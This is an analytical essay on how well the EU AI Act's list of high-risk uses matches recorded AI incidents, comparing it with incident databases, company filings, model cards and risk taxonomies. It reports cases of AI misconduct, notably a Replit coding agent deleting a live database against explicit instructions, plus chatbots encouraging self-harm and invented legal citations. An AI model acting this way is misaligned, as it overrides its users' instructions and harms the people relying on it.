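A defender of the Act can reply that most of this remainder is not a gap. The high-risk rules tell the providers of particular systems how to build, test and document them. A company that sells hiring software can check it for bias, but it cannot stop a stranger from using another company's tool to impersonate a pensioner's grandson. The stranger is a matter for fraud law and the police, so scams are a poor test of Annex III. The covered share can also fall without any fault in the list. If fraud grows faster than other incidents, the share shrinks even when hiring and credit systems are as safe as before.

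This is right about a large part of the record, but misuse can't account for all of the remainder. Suppose that none of the 567 malicious incidents in the June export falls in the prohibited or high-risk class, which is the assumption most favourable to the Act. Removing them leaves 931 incidents. If 31% of the original 1,498 were covered, that is 464 incidents, so the coverage of the rest is

464 ÷ 931 ≈ 50%

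Some malicious incidents presumably do have a high-risk or prohibited label, and each one lowers this figure. By the tracker's own labels, at least half of the incidents without a malicious actor therefore also fall outside the list. The same calculation with the older 38% would give a ceiling of about 61%, which still leaves at least about 39% of these incidents outside the list.

The Act also treats misuse less consistently than the reply suggests. Its new prohibition on generating non-consensual intimate images targets tools that individuals abuse, and its duty to mark synthetic content is partly a defence against deception. Legislators evidently believed that duties on toolmakers can limit some kinds of misuse. The disagreement is therefore about whether such duties would reduce fraud enough to justify the burden they impose. Incident databases can't settle this, because they don't show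 how often criminals failed when a tool had good safeguards.

If the reply is accepted in full, Annex III should be described more narrowly, as a list of risks from institutions that use AI on people. Its coverage of AI harm in general would then not be a fair test of it. Gasiola and colleagues explain that the Act's risk levels come from an abstract assessment by legislators and the Commission. That method does not guarantee that the levels match the distribution of recorded harm.

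### Coverage among severe incidents

The 31% figure is a share of entries and does not account for severity, so it would understate the value of the Act's list if the list left out thousands of small scams but covered the worst harms.

The tracker has the data for such a comparison. It rates ten types of harm from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. Visitors to the website can filter incidents by severity and view them by AI Act level, but its text includes no coverage figure for severe incidents.

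The indirect evidence is mixed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories* reports that malicious actors account for a growing share of incidents that caused several types of moderate or severe harm. This suggests that the Act's listed categories cover a shrinking share of severe incidents too. TechRound's report on the Cybernews count describes unsafe and violent content, with 37 cases in 2025, as the most severe group. The Act does not list this use either.

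Giudici and colleagues scored each type of harm by how far its ratings lean towards the top of the scale. Among harms that incidents caused directly, malicious content scored highest, at 0.36. Civil rights harm followed at 0.32 and differential treatment, meaning unequal treatment of groups, at 0.30. Preventing these last two harms is one of the main purposes of Annex III. Physical harm scored only 0.27, but the score is a poor measure of how bad the injuries were, since it covers all 1,498 incidents and most of them injured nobody.

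Giudici and colleagues also calculated an index of concentration. Environmental, infrastructure and property harms rank highest on it, and they suggest that these may deserve closer attention. The index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating. Environmental harm scores 0.461 and ranks first because the model gave almost every incident the same low rating for it. The ranking therefore doesn't measure severity, as they caution.

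Even a published figure for severe incidents would be unreliable. Only 10 of the 1,498 incidents have the top rating for direct financial harm, so changing one label would move coverage within that group by ten percentage points. The severity ratings are also uncertain. The two human reviewers in the MIT pilot reached a weighted kappa of 0.31 on severity, well below their agreement on the AI Act level. Mylius estimated from earlier spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

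Mandatory reports may eventually provide better data on severe harm because, as TIME notes, only the most serious incidents meet the reporting thresholds of the AI Act and California's SB 53. But reports under the AI Act will cover only the regulated classes, so they will not show how much severe harm occurs outside them.

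## Which harms did the list of uses name in advance, and which did it leave out?

Finding out which harms the drafters anticipated requires checking, for each documented incident, which category covers it, if any, and whether the harm was already public when the drafters wrote. The 31% figure doesn't provide that detail. The check applies to both the list the Commission proposed in April 2021 and the revised one the Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024. The ten cases below are a selection, so the number the lists covered doesn't measure overall coverage. Several happened outside the EU, and for those the test is whether the list would have included the same system if someone had sold or used it in the EU.

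### The two versions of the list

The draft already had the eight areas of the final Annex III and four prohibitions, but neither covered deepfakes. Instead, Article 52, which the European Audiovisual Observatory singled out in its summary, required anyone using AI to make realistic fake images, audio or video to disclose that they had done so. Fernandez, a University of Luxembourg researcher who analysed the proposal, noted that regulators worried about deepfakes mainly because of image-based sexual abuse and disinformation. She also had doubts about how anyone would enforce the disclosure duty.

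Police software for *detecting* deepfakes, by contrast, was on the draft's high-risk list. This follows from how the drafters thought about risk, though it looks backwards. A wrong result from a police tool can help convict an innocent person, and the police are an institution with formal power over that person. Someone who makes a fake video at home has no such power.

During the negotiations, legislators dropped the entry on deepfake detection and added several others, including monitoring students during tests, emotion recognition in general, the pricing of life and health insurance, and attempts to influence elections.

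### Harms the list covers

**Wrongful arrests.** In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial recognition software matched shop footage to an old photo from his driving licence. He had not been there. The case became public that June, ten months before the draft, so the harm was already known when the list was written. Both versions of the list include remote biometric identification, which covers searches of recorded footage as well as live cameras. In February 2023 the same police force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with, again after a false match.

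It is less clear whether the Act's duties would have prevented either arrest. The Act forbids police from making a decision against someone based solely on such a match. But the Detroit police had also put Williams's photo in a line-up, where a security contractor who had seen only the footage picked it out. A police force could argue that an arrest like this one was not based on the software alone.

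**Hiring.** In October 2018 it became public that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool. The tool had learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Both versions of the list cover recruitment software in point 4(a). In 2023, a job applicant named Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. His claims are still allegations, but incident databases record allegations too.

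**Welfare fraud.** The Dutch childcare benefits scandal was already very well known when the Commission published its draft, as the Dutch government had resigned over it three months earlier, in January 2021. As Smuha (2025) explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, the adopted Act also adds a directly relevant duty for public authorities, which must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. However, the scope of the entry is still partly unclear. In the consultation for the Commission's yearly review of the list, several respondents objected that point 5(a) does not explicitly mention systems for managing access to social welfare and social housing.

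**Exam proctoring.** In 2020 Robin Pocornie, a student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, found that the proctoring software for her online exams often failed to detect her face unless she shone a lamp on it. Pocornie, who is Black, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which concluded in 2023 that the software had not discriminated against her. Students in several countries had made similar complaints since the start of the pandemic. The draft covered systems for "assessing students", which fits proctoring poorly because detecting cheating is different from grading answers. Legislators evidently noticed the omission, because point 3(d) of the adopted list, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, names the monitoring and detection of prohibited behaviour during tests.

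All four harms were public before April 2021, so none of these entries is a prediction in the strict sense. They still did some work as forecasts, because the same kinds of harm kept happening. The best evidence for this is the European Commission's review, which sorted 3,791 incidents that the OECD monitor had recorded between 1 January 2024 and 31 May 2025. The Commission started the clock in January 2024 because the negotiations on the Act had just ended, which largely removes the problem of old incidents flattering a new list. Among the incidents likely to be on the list it found:

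- surveillance cameras with facial recognition, used to identify suspects
- software that scans CVs, and tools that monitor employees on work platforms
- an algorithm that flagged housing benefit recipients for fraud and caused needless investigations
- tools that assess the risk to victims of domestic violence
- cameras that track and identify migrants

The review gives no count for any of these. The press summaries in the monitor had too little detail to work out exact proportions, so the Commission used phrases such as "a substantial portion". By its rough figures, about a tenth of the 3,791 incidents fell within any of the eight areas, well below the 26% that the MIT tracker classes as high-risk.

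### Deepfake fraud

In 2019, the head of a British energy company transferred €220,000 after a phone call in which software imitated the voice of his boss at the German parent company. Early in 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes. The first case happened well over a year before the draft, so the drafters could have known about this harm.

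Neither version of the list includes scams that use AI. The transparency duty applies, but criminals ignore it. The ban in Article 5(1)(a) may also apply. It covers AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm. The Commission's review concluded that scams could fall under this ban or the one on exploiting vulnerabilities. Two conditions are hard to meet. The financial harm must be significant, and it must have a plausible causal link to the AI system. The Arup loss would surely be significant, but a pensioner's loss of a few hundred euros might not be. The Commission wants to see how the member states interpret the threshold.

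Fraud law covers both cases, and so far the AI Act adds little for the toolmaker beyond the duty to mark synthetic output.

### Sexualised images made without consent

An app called DeepNude, which turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes, appeared in June 2019 and closed within days after a public outcry, but copies and successors spread. In September 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, parents in the Spanish town of Almendralejo discovered that boys had made fake nudes of their classmates and passed them around. The adopted text nevertheless treated these tools as the draft had, with a transparency duty to label the images as artificial, which does very little for the people shown in them.

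The largest case came after the AI Act was adopted. From late December 2025 into January 2026, users of the social network X told its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos that other people had posted, and some of the photos showed children. Many of the requests were for bikinis or transparent underwear. X restricted the feature under public pressure, and the Commission opened proceedings against the company under the Digital Services Act. No prohibition in the AI Act applied, so the Digital Services Act was the main EU instrument available. According to the Commission's review, Article 5 of the AI Act banned systems that manipulate people or exploit their weaknesses so that they behave harmfully, and a tool that makes a fake nude does not manipulate the person it depicts.

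The same article may therefore cover a deepfake that tricks its viewer, but it did not cover one that degrades its subject until 2 December 2026, when the new prohibition took effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars providers from selling a system intended to make such images. It also bars them from selling, without adequate safeguards, a system for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Grok as it worked in January 2026 would probably have fallen under this second ban where it produced nudity.

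The ban would not have covered everything Grok did, though. It covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the recitals exclude partially nude pictures that show neither. A fake picture of a real woman in an ordinary bikini, made to humiliate her, is therefore not banned. Data protection law, criminal law and the rules for platforms may still apply.

### Election deepfakes

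The list only partly anticipated faked election recordings. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a faked recording circulated in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Legislators did add an entry on elections, and point 8(b) of the adopted list covers systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election". That wording leaves out general voice-cloning tools, which are not intended for that purpose even if someone uses them for it.

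The Commission's review found a significant number of political disinformation incidents that fit the area's theme but that no listed use clearly describes. The Commission left the question to its guidelines on high-risk systems. In the meantime, it pointed to the transparency duty, the Digital Services Act and the EU's regulation on political advertising.

### Companion chatbots and self-harm

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on the platform Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October. Belgian newspapers had already reported a similar case in March 2023, the suicide of a man who had spent weeks discussing his fears about the climate with a chatbot. When the Commission wrote its draft, almost the only warning had come from a test in October 2020, when the French company Nabla tried out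 the language model GPT-3 as a medical assistant and it told a pretend patient that he should kill himself.

Drafters in 2021 could reasonably have missed this, but the Belgian case was already nine months old when legislators settled the text in December 2023.

The adopted Act covers such chatbots only at the edges. The Commission's review lists the possibilities, after one member state had asked whether self-help chatbots should be high-risk:

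- A chatbot sold as a treatment for a mental illness is probably a medical device, so EU rules on medical devices apply.
- The most harmful ones may fall under the prohibitions on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities.
- One that recognises emotions is high-risk under point 1(c).
- All of them have to disclose that they are machines.

The third route is narrower than it sounds, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data such as a face or a voice, so a chatbot that infers a teenager's desperation from typed words does not qualify. The disclosure duty would help in some cases. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, opens with a companion chatbot that posed as a 25-year-old man and lured a 13-year-old girl to a park. But people can become dependent on a chatbot even when they know what it is, and Character.AI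 showed users a notice that its characters were not real. The Commission concluded that most self-help chatbots match no entry in Annex III, and it put them under observation.

### Invented citations in court filings

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them $5,000. Many similar cases have followed. People knew in 2021 that language models produced false statements, but no lawyer had yet filed a brief citing decisions invented by one, so it is understandable that the draft left this harm out.

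The list nearly covers this case. Point 8(a) includes systems that help a *judicial authority* research and interpret facts and law, but a lawyer is not a judicial authority. In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors from AI tools their staff had used. In the EU, a research product sold to courts would be high-risk, while one that made the same mistakes but was sold to law firms would not. The distinction is defensible because a judge decides the case and a lawyer only argues it, and an opponent or the court can catch a false citation, though the client suffers if nobody does.

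The transparency duty does not help here, because the lawyers knew they were using a chatbot. Court rules and professional discipline have dealt with most of the known cases, probably better than a product rule would have.

### Agents that damage data in ordinary office use

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building a business application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the application's live database, although he had told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologised, and Lemkin recovered the data. No comparable product existed in April 2021, and hardly any did when legislators settled the final text. This is the only one of the ten cases that nobody working on either version could easily have foreseen.

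The Act has no legal category called "agent". Nannini and colleagues regard this as deliberate, since the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. In their analysis, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk under point 4(a). A customer service agent becomes high-risk if someone connects it to decisions on credit or insurance. For a coding agent, the Act imposes only transparency duties, though the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, may also apply if the agent's code ends up in such a product.

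Yet the technology is nearly the same in each case, and the coding agent can do considerable damage. According to Nannini and colleagues, a draft European standard on cybersecurity explicitly treats open-ended code execution as a risk. But that standard supports the requirements for high-risk systems, which a coding agent normally doesn't have to meet. The most relevant listed use is safety components in critical digital infrastructure, and a tool for writing office software is not intended as one.

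The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, also has a gap. It allows compensation for destroyed data, but not for data used for professional purposes, so a business in Lemkin's position would have to rely on its contract.

### Two kinds of omission

The omissions have different causes. Fraud and sexualised images were documented by 2019, and disinformation was a familiar worry, so the drafters knew about these harms and judged a disclosure duty to be enough. For companion chatbots, false citations and coding agents, they had little or no record to learn from. By the end of 2023, that was still true only of coding agents. Better forecasting would not have fixed the first group of omissions, because the drafters either underestimated those harms or chose the wrong remedy.

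### Institutions and private users

A study of 499 generative AI incidents helps explain why the omissions cluster where they do. For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) took every incident involving generative AI from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two of the researchers coded each incident by hand for who suffered harm, what the harm was and what went wrong, and settled every disagreement by discussion.

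How someone used the system was at least part of the problem in 301 of the 499 incidents. Malicious use was the most common single cause, at 198 incidents (40%). Another 80 involved AI where people expected human work or did not want AI. Failures in development, such as false statements or weak safeguards, played a part in 118.

Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. Harms to autonomy were the most frequent category and consisted largely of impersonation. In all but one case, they fell on someone other than the user. Li and colleagues argue that this breaks an ordinary form of accountability, in which the people who benefit from a technology also bear its risks.

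Harm to people who were not using the system is not new. The Dutch parents had not used the benefits algorithm, and Robert Williams had not used facial recognition. These cases differ from the newer ones in who used the system. Annex III mostly describes institutions, such as employers, schools, banks and police forces, that make decisions about people. An institution buys a product for a stated purpose, keeps records, and has an address that an inspector can visit. The law can therefore rely on the provider, who knows what the customer wants the product for and can test it for that purpose.

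None of this holds for a private person with a general image generator. The tool's stated purpose is harmless, only the user knows the harmful one, and nobody keeps a file. The Act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties of a deployer, its term for whoever puts a system to use. An extreme example is a September 2026 entry in the AI Incident Database about a student who attacked three five-year-old boys with a knife in Zurich in 2024 and had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the attack. Lists of institutional uses don't cover such cases.

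The explanation fits fraud, sexualised images and election deepfakes well, but it fits the others less well. Sewell Setzer and Lemkin were themselves the users. In the study by Li and colleagues, users who suffered harm had most often run into false output, which is a product failure rather than something anyone intended. Another September entry in the AI Incident Database describes an AI scribe that wrongly recorded an Australian patient as taking psychedelic mushrooms. In that case an institution did use AI on a person, but only to write notes, and the list concerns decisions. Companion chatbots, coding agents and note-takers are all sold for purposes that don't sound dangerous.

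Li and colleagues expect deepfake impersonations to be over-reported in their data, a usual bias in databases built from news. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, they coded the worst plausible outcome. They also compare their results with an analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, which found that most harm was not malicious and that it fell mainly on people who interacted directly with the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to a real difference between generative and older AI, but part of it may come from definitions. If a program reads a job applicant's CV, for example, one team could count the applicant as interacting with the program and another might not.

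### Listed uses with few recorded incidents

The list can also err by naming uses that cause little harm. Nobody has published the number of incidents for each entry, so the best available clue is which uses are missing from the examples in the Commission's review. Its examples of incidents covered by a listed use come from five of the eight areas, with none from critical infrastructure, education, or justice and democratic processes. The review does name the last two among the areas where incidents most commonly arose, so critical infrastructure appears to have had the fewest incidents. Within the five areas, the review gives no example for insurance pricing, the handling of emergency calls, lie detectors or the examination of asylum claims.

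Either the drafters overrated these risks, or the harm occurs but rarely reaches the news. The second explanation is more plausible when a failure would be hard to see.

Journalists seldom hear about administrative decisions such as faulty insurance prices and asylum assessments. The study of 202 incidents reports that developers, governments and organisations that adopt AI rarely disclose incidents themselves, and that events known only inside these bodies are missing or under-represented in its data. The absence of reports about such decisions is therefore almost no evidence that they are safe.

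A power cut or a water failure is different, because everyone notices it, though the operator may not reveal that AI played a part. The absence of incidents does carry some weight here, but the period is short. Suppose that a serious AI failure in European infrastructure happened once every four years on average, and independently of earlier ones. The chance of seeing none in the 17 months the Commission examined would then be

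e^(−17/48) ≈ 0.70

So a risk that most people would want regulated can still have a 70% chance of producing no recorded incidents. It's also possible that few operators let AI control anything safety-critical yet, in which case the entry is early rather than wrong.

On balance, the record doesn't show that any listed use was overrated, but it could hardly do so given what the databases miss. The Commission also asks for more evidence to add a use than to keep one. When one member state proposed adding systems that grant driving or firearms licences, the Commission cited scant evidence of risk. It made a similar argument about AI for self-taught learning, for which it had found no incidents. To remove a use, however, the Commission has to demonstrate that it no longer poses a high risk, and most of the 547 respondents to the consultation did not ask for any removals. Uses listed in 2024 therefore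 have an advantage over later candidates that has little to do with recorded harm.

### The ten cases compared

In the table, "public before the draft" means that at least one incident of that kind had become public before April 2021. The last column lists rules that cover part of the harm, including duties under the Act that are lighter than those for high-risk systems.

| Case | Draft list, April 2021 | Adopted text, 2024 | Public before the draft? | Partly caught by |
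|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition (Williams, 2020; Woodruff, 2023) | High-risk, point 1 | High-risk, point 1(a) | Yes | Police and civil rights law |
| Biased hiring tools (Amazon, 2018; Workday, alleged 2023) | High-risk, point 4(a) | High-risk, point 4(a) | Yes | Discrimination law |
| Welfare fraud detection (Dutch childcare benefits) | High-risk, point 5(a) | High-risk, point 5(a) | Yes | Administrative and data protection law |
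| Exam proctoring (Amsterdam, 2020) | Doubtful, point 3(b) | High-risk, point 3(d) | Yes | Discrimination law |
| Deepfake fraud (energy company, 2019; Arup, 2024) | Transparency duty only | Transparency duty; possibly prohibited | Yes | Fraud law |
| Sexualised images (Almendralejo, 2023; Grok, 2025–26) | Transparency duty only | Transparency duty only; many prohibited since December 2026 | Yes | Digital Services Act, criminal law |
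| Election deepfakes (Slovakia, 2023) | Transparency duty only | Transparency duty; point 8(b) doubtful | Known mainly as a worry | Digital Services Act, rules on political advertising |
| Companion chatbots and self-harm (Belgium, 2023; Setzer, 2024) | Transparency duty only | Transparency duty; the worst possibly prohibited | Only in a test | Medical device rules, for some |
| Invented citations (*Mata v. Avianca*, 2023) | Not covered | Not covered | No | Court rules, professional discipline |
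| Office agents that destroy data (Replit, 2025) | Not covered | Not covered | No | Contract law; Cyber Resilience Act, for some |

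## Did other lists of risks anticipate incidents better?

While legislators were drafting the AI Act, companies were warning investors about AI risks, developers were documenting their models' weaknesses, and researchers were publishing taxonomies of possible harms. Some of these lists named harms that Annex III leaves out, such as scams and false information. Whether they were better forecasts depends a good deal on how broad their categories were and when they were written.

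### What companies told their investors

The strictest test uses dated documents. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these warnings with the incidents that followed. They began with 9,001 incidents from the three databases and collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a registered company, and 1,901 of those had usable filings from both before and after the event.

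Language models then gave each incident one of 24 risk types and looked for the same types in the companies' risk warnings. Their labels agreed closely with a human coder's, with a kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages from filings. Each incident has one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | Had the company named the risk type before? | Did it name the type, or report the incident, afterwards? | Incidents |
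|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
| Missed | No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

Only the covered and dropped incidents, 852 in total (45%), count as anticipated. Gemini's hostile reply to a student is one of the covered incidents. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet had not named that type of risk and did not add it afterwards, so the incident counts as missed.

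Companies named the risk type, before or after the event, for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to social systems, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Some companies disclose far more than others, and companies have different kinds of incidents, but these differences explain less than half of the gap. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this by repeatedly shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. In the shuffled data, companies had warned in advance of 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms, compared with 62% and 1% in the real data.

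The share of incidents that companies' risk disclosures missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but the number missed stayed at roughly 25 to 35 per quarter. The share fell because the number of incidents whose risk type companies did disclose rose from about 20 to about 70 per quarter.

Most companies seem to have added AI warnings because AI was getting so much attention, rather than in response to their own accidents. Companies began to disclose a new risk type 972 times, and 94% of these disclosures came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at that company within the previous year. Tesla is the clearest exception. It has warned about its driver-assistance features since February 2016, and it had named the risk type in advance for 93% of its incidents.

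### How much the score depends on category width

Allmendinger and colleagues also measured how much wider categories raise coverage, by repeating the comparison at two coarser levels.

| What counts as a match | Covered | Missed | System failures missed | Social harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24 types) | 44.5% | 50.0% | 33% | 98% |
| Same domain (7 domains) | 52.4% | 42.3% | 33% | 58% |
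| Any mention of AI harm | 71.1% | 25.5% | 20% | 33% |

Every row uses the same filings and incidents. The missed share nearly halves because the last row counts a warning about any AI harm as a warning about every AI harm. A quarter of incidents are still missed because the companies involved never mentioned AI harm.

Social harms show why the middle row is misleading. One of the seven domains covers both damage to the public's sources of information and ordinary false statements by chatbots, so a company that had warned of inaccurate chatbot answers gets credit for anticipating damage to a country's news media.

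The effect also works in the other direction. Two language models separately reread 94 of the covered incidents beside the matching passages. Each found that the passage described the harm in 89 of them, but often only in general terms, such as Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed." The passage described the same kind of system or use in only 46 or 51 cases, depending on the model. If only these specific warnings counted, and if the sample is typical, the covered share would be

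44.5% × 46 ÷ 94 ≈ 22%

or about 24% with the other model's count. The same companies therefore covered somewhere between a fifth and nearly three quarters of their incidents, depending on how precise a warning has to be.

The filings' 45% is higher than the MIT tracker's 31% for the AI Act, but this is not good evidence that the filings anticipated incidents better, because the two studies cover different mixes of incidents. Malicious use makes up 43% of the tracker's 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the securities study's 1,901, largely because many reports of scams and deepfakes name no company that provided or used the system. The securities study therefore leaves out most of the incidents that the Act handles worst. Without malicious incidents, the Act's coverage could be as high as 50% by the tracker's labels.

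### What developers wrote in model cards

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses and limits. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) is based on 461,181 model cards collected in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Only 64,116 cards had a section related to risk, and about 85% of those contained no real information, usually because the developer had not filled in the template. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks.

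A language model sorted these mentions into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from published research. It did the same for 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Rao and colleagues then compared both with the 967 risks that the repository held at the time. The table gives five of the domains:

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
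|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Human-computer interaction | under 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxicity, which made up 44% of their mentions and 27% of incidents, and about failures and limitations, which made up 37% of mentions and 24% of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both have a blind spot for malicious use and misinformation.

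This is convincing for developers, although the 37,401 mentions include text copied from one card to another, so they partly reflect which cards people copied most. The case is weaker for researchers, because malicious use makes up 17% of their risks and 22% of incidents, a fairly small gap.

More importantly, these percentages measure emphasis. A list that mentions fraud once has still named it, and a good list needn't devote 15% of its entries to fraud just because 15% of news reports concern it. Rao and colleagues point out that news reports under-record slow harms such as unemployment, so researchers may be right to give those harms more space. The study also doesn't examine whether a developer wrote a warning before a particular incident, so it can't show foresight in the way the dated filings can.

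### The MIT repository as a set of predictions

For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) searched systematically for published frameworks that classify AI risks. The March 2026 version sorts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. These subdomains are the 24 risk types in the securities study.

Allmendinger and colleagues gave every incident one of the repository's 24 types, and 22 of the types occurred among their 1,901 matched incidents. But the repository was bound to do well as a forecast, because it combines 74 lists, most of which appeared after 2020, when many of the harms were already public. Slattery and colleagues also revised its categories until every relevant risk fitted somewhere. The repository gives no likelihood or severity for any risk, so a legislator could not have used it to decide which ones to regulate.

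Individual frameworks are a fairer comparison with a law. The median framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers all of them. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of frameworks, cyberattacks and weapons in 60%, fraud and scams in 37%, and overreliance (which includes emotional dependence on a chatbot) in 33%. Only 7% include risks from interactions between AI systems.

Five of the frameworks date from before 2021, so their creators could not have drawn on the Commission's draft or on later incidents. Slattery and colleagues coded only one of the five, a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, as covering fraud and scams. They coded two as covering overreliance and one as covering unfair discrimination, which was among the Commission's main concerns. The draft therefore did better on discrimination than most of these earlier frameworks. The comparison is a little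 unfair to researchers, though, because Slattery and colleagues excluded works about a single kind of risk, and much of the early research on biased algorithms was about bias alone.

By the end of 2021, researchers had a better list. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) covers 13 of the 24 subdomains, including fraud, false information and overreliance. Its discussion of fraud cites experiments in which small models, trained on a person's chat history, predicted that person's replies with some accuracy, and it warns that such techniques could make scams more effective. The paper came out eight months after the Commission's draft, but a year before ChatGPT and two years before legislators settled the final text, so they could have read it.

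A rough test suggests that breadth wasn't the only reason frameworks did well. The six most frequent types of harm in RiskNet, an outside measure of which harms are common, appear in 47% of frameworks on average, compared with 31% for the other 18 subdomains. If frameworks had picked their subdomains at random, the two averages would be about the same, so researchers were somewhat better than chance at naming the common harms. Part of this is probably hindsight, since most of the frameworks are recent. Fraud appears in 37% of frameworks, barely above the 35% average for all subdomains.

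### Company policies and binding rules

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compares eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China with 16 policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read every line themselves to avoid errors a language model might introduce, and extracted 314 risks in 45 broader categories. The company policies are mostly terms of use, which tell customers what they may not do with a model.

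The AI Act's binding requirements covered only 7 of the 45 categories. Adding the GDPR and the recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, which create no duties themselves, raises the EU's total to 23. Legislators were therefore aware of many more risks than they chose to regulate. Company policies together covered more categories than government policies did, and they dealt with self-harm, for example, in more detail.

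But company policies had gaps too, and some were the same as the Act's. The researchers grouped the 16 documents into 13 sets, and only the set from Stability AI, which makes image generators, specifically covered non-consensual nudity. Two sets covered fraudulent schemes, those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu. None covered harm to workers' rights and jobs, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did address.

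The count again depends on how broadly the categories are read. On a narrow reading, 2 of the 13 sets of policies anticipated AI scams, but all 13 did on a broad one, because every set also prohibited unlawful activity in general, and fraud is unlawful. The broad reading gives the companies too much credit, since a general ban on crime doesn't show that they foresaw which crimes a model would make easier.

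*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a newer project that covers many more government documents. Researchers had a language model score more than 950 laws, proposals and other documents by how extensively they discuss each of the 24 subdomains. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), good coverage requires clear, specific references and several sentences of description. Security weaknesses of AI systems and lack of transparency were among the most discussed subdomains, and risks from interacting AI systems were among the least.

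Legislators' attention did not closely follow the incident record. Security weaknesses made up only 1% of the incidents in Rao and colleagues' study, though 9% in RiskNet. But the scores measure how much the documents discuss a risk rather than what duties they impose, and most of the documents are American and federal. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which worked on the mapping, also found that the model tended to report coverage where there was little. Its *AI Governance Map* warns that the model misinterpreted "governance failure", which scored among the most discussed subdomains.

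### Why the gaps have different causes

A company may foresee a harm and still leave it out of its filings. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks that matter to investors, so harm to other people belongs in a filing only if it threatens the company through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 383 incidents of system failure and related problems that fell under a type of risk companies had disclosed. For 245 of them, the relevant passages mentioned only the company as a possible victim.

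Filings almost never mention harms to social systems, probably because these harms fall on the public at large, so there is rarely one person with a claim against the company. This is partly true of fraud too. When scammers place deepfake adverts on Facebook, the victims lose the money, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Companies missed 42% of fraud incidents, compared with 33% of system failures. The size of the harm also matters, since a single misleading image in Google's search results is unlikely to affect Alphabet's revenue enough to interest an investor.

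Legislators have no such reason to ignore third parties. They left fraud and sexualised images off the high-risk list because they thought requiring disclosure was enough.

Companies also have less reason than legislators to keep their lists short. A company can add a vague sentence about flawed AI at almost no expense, and the sentence may even protect it from investors who later complain that nobody warned them. When legislators add a use to Annex III, every provider in that market has to test and document its systems, so legislators have good reason to keep entries few and narrow. A narrow list will score worse than a broad one that reflects the same amount of foresight.

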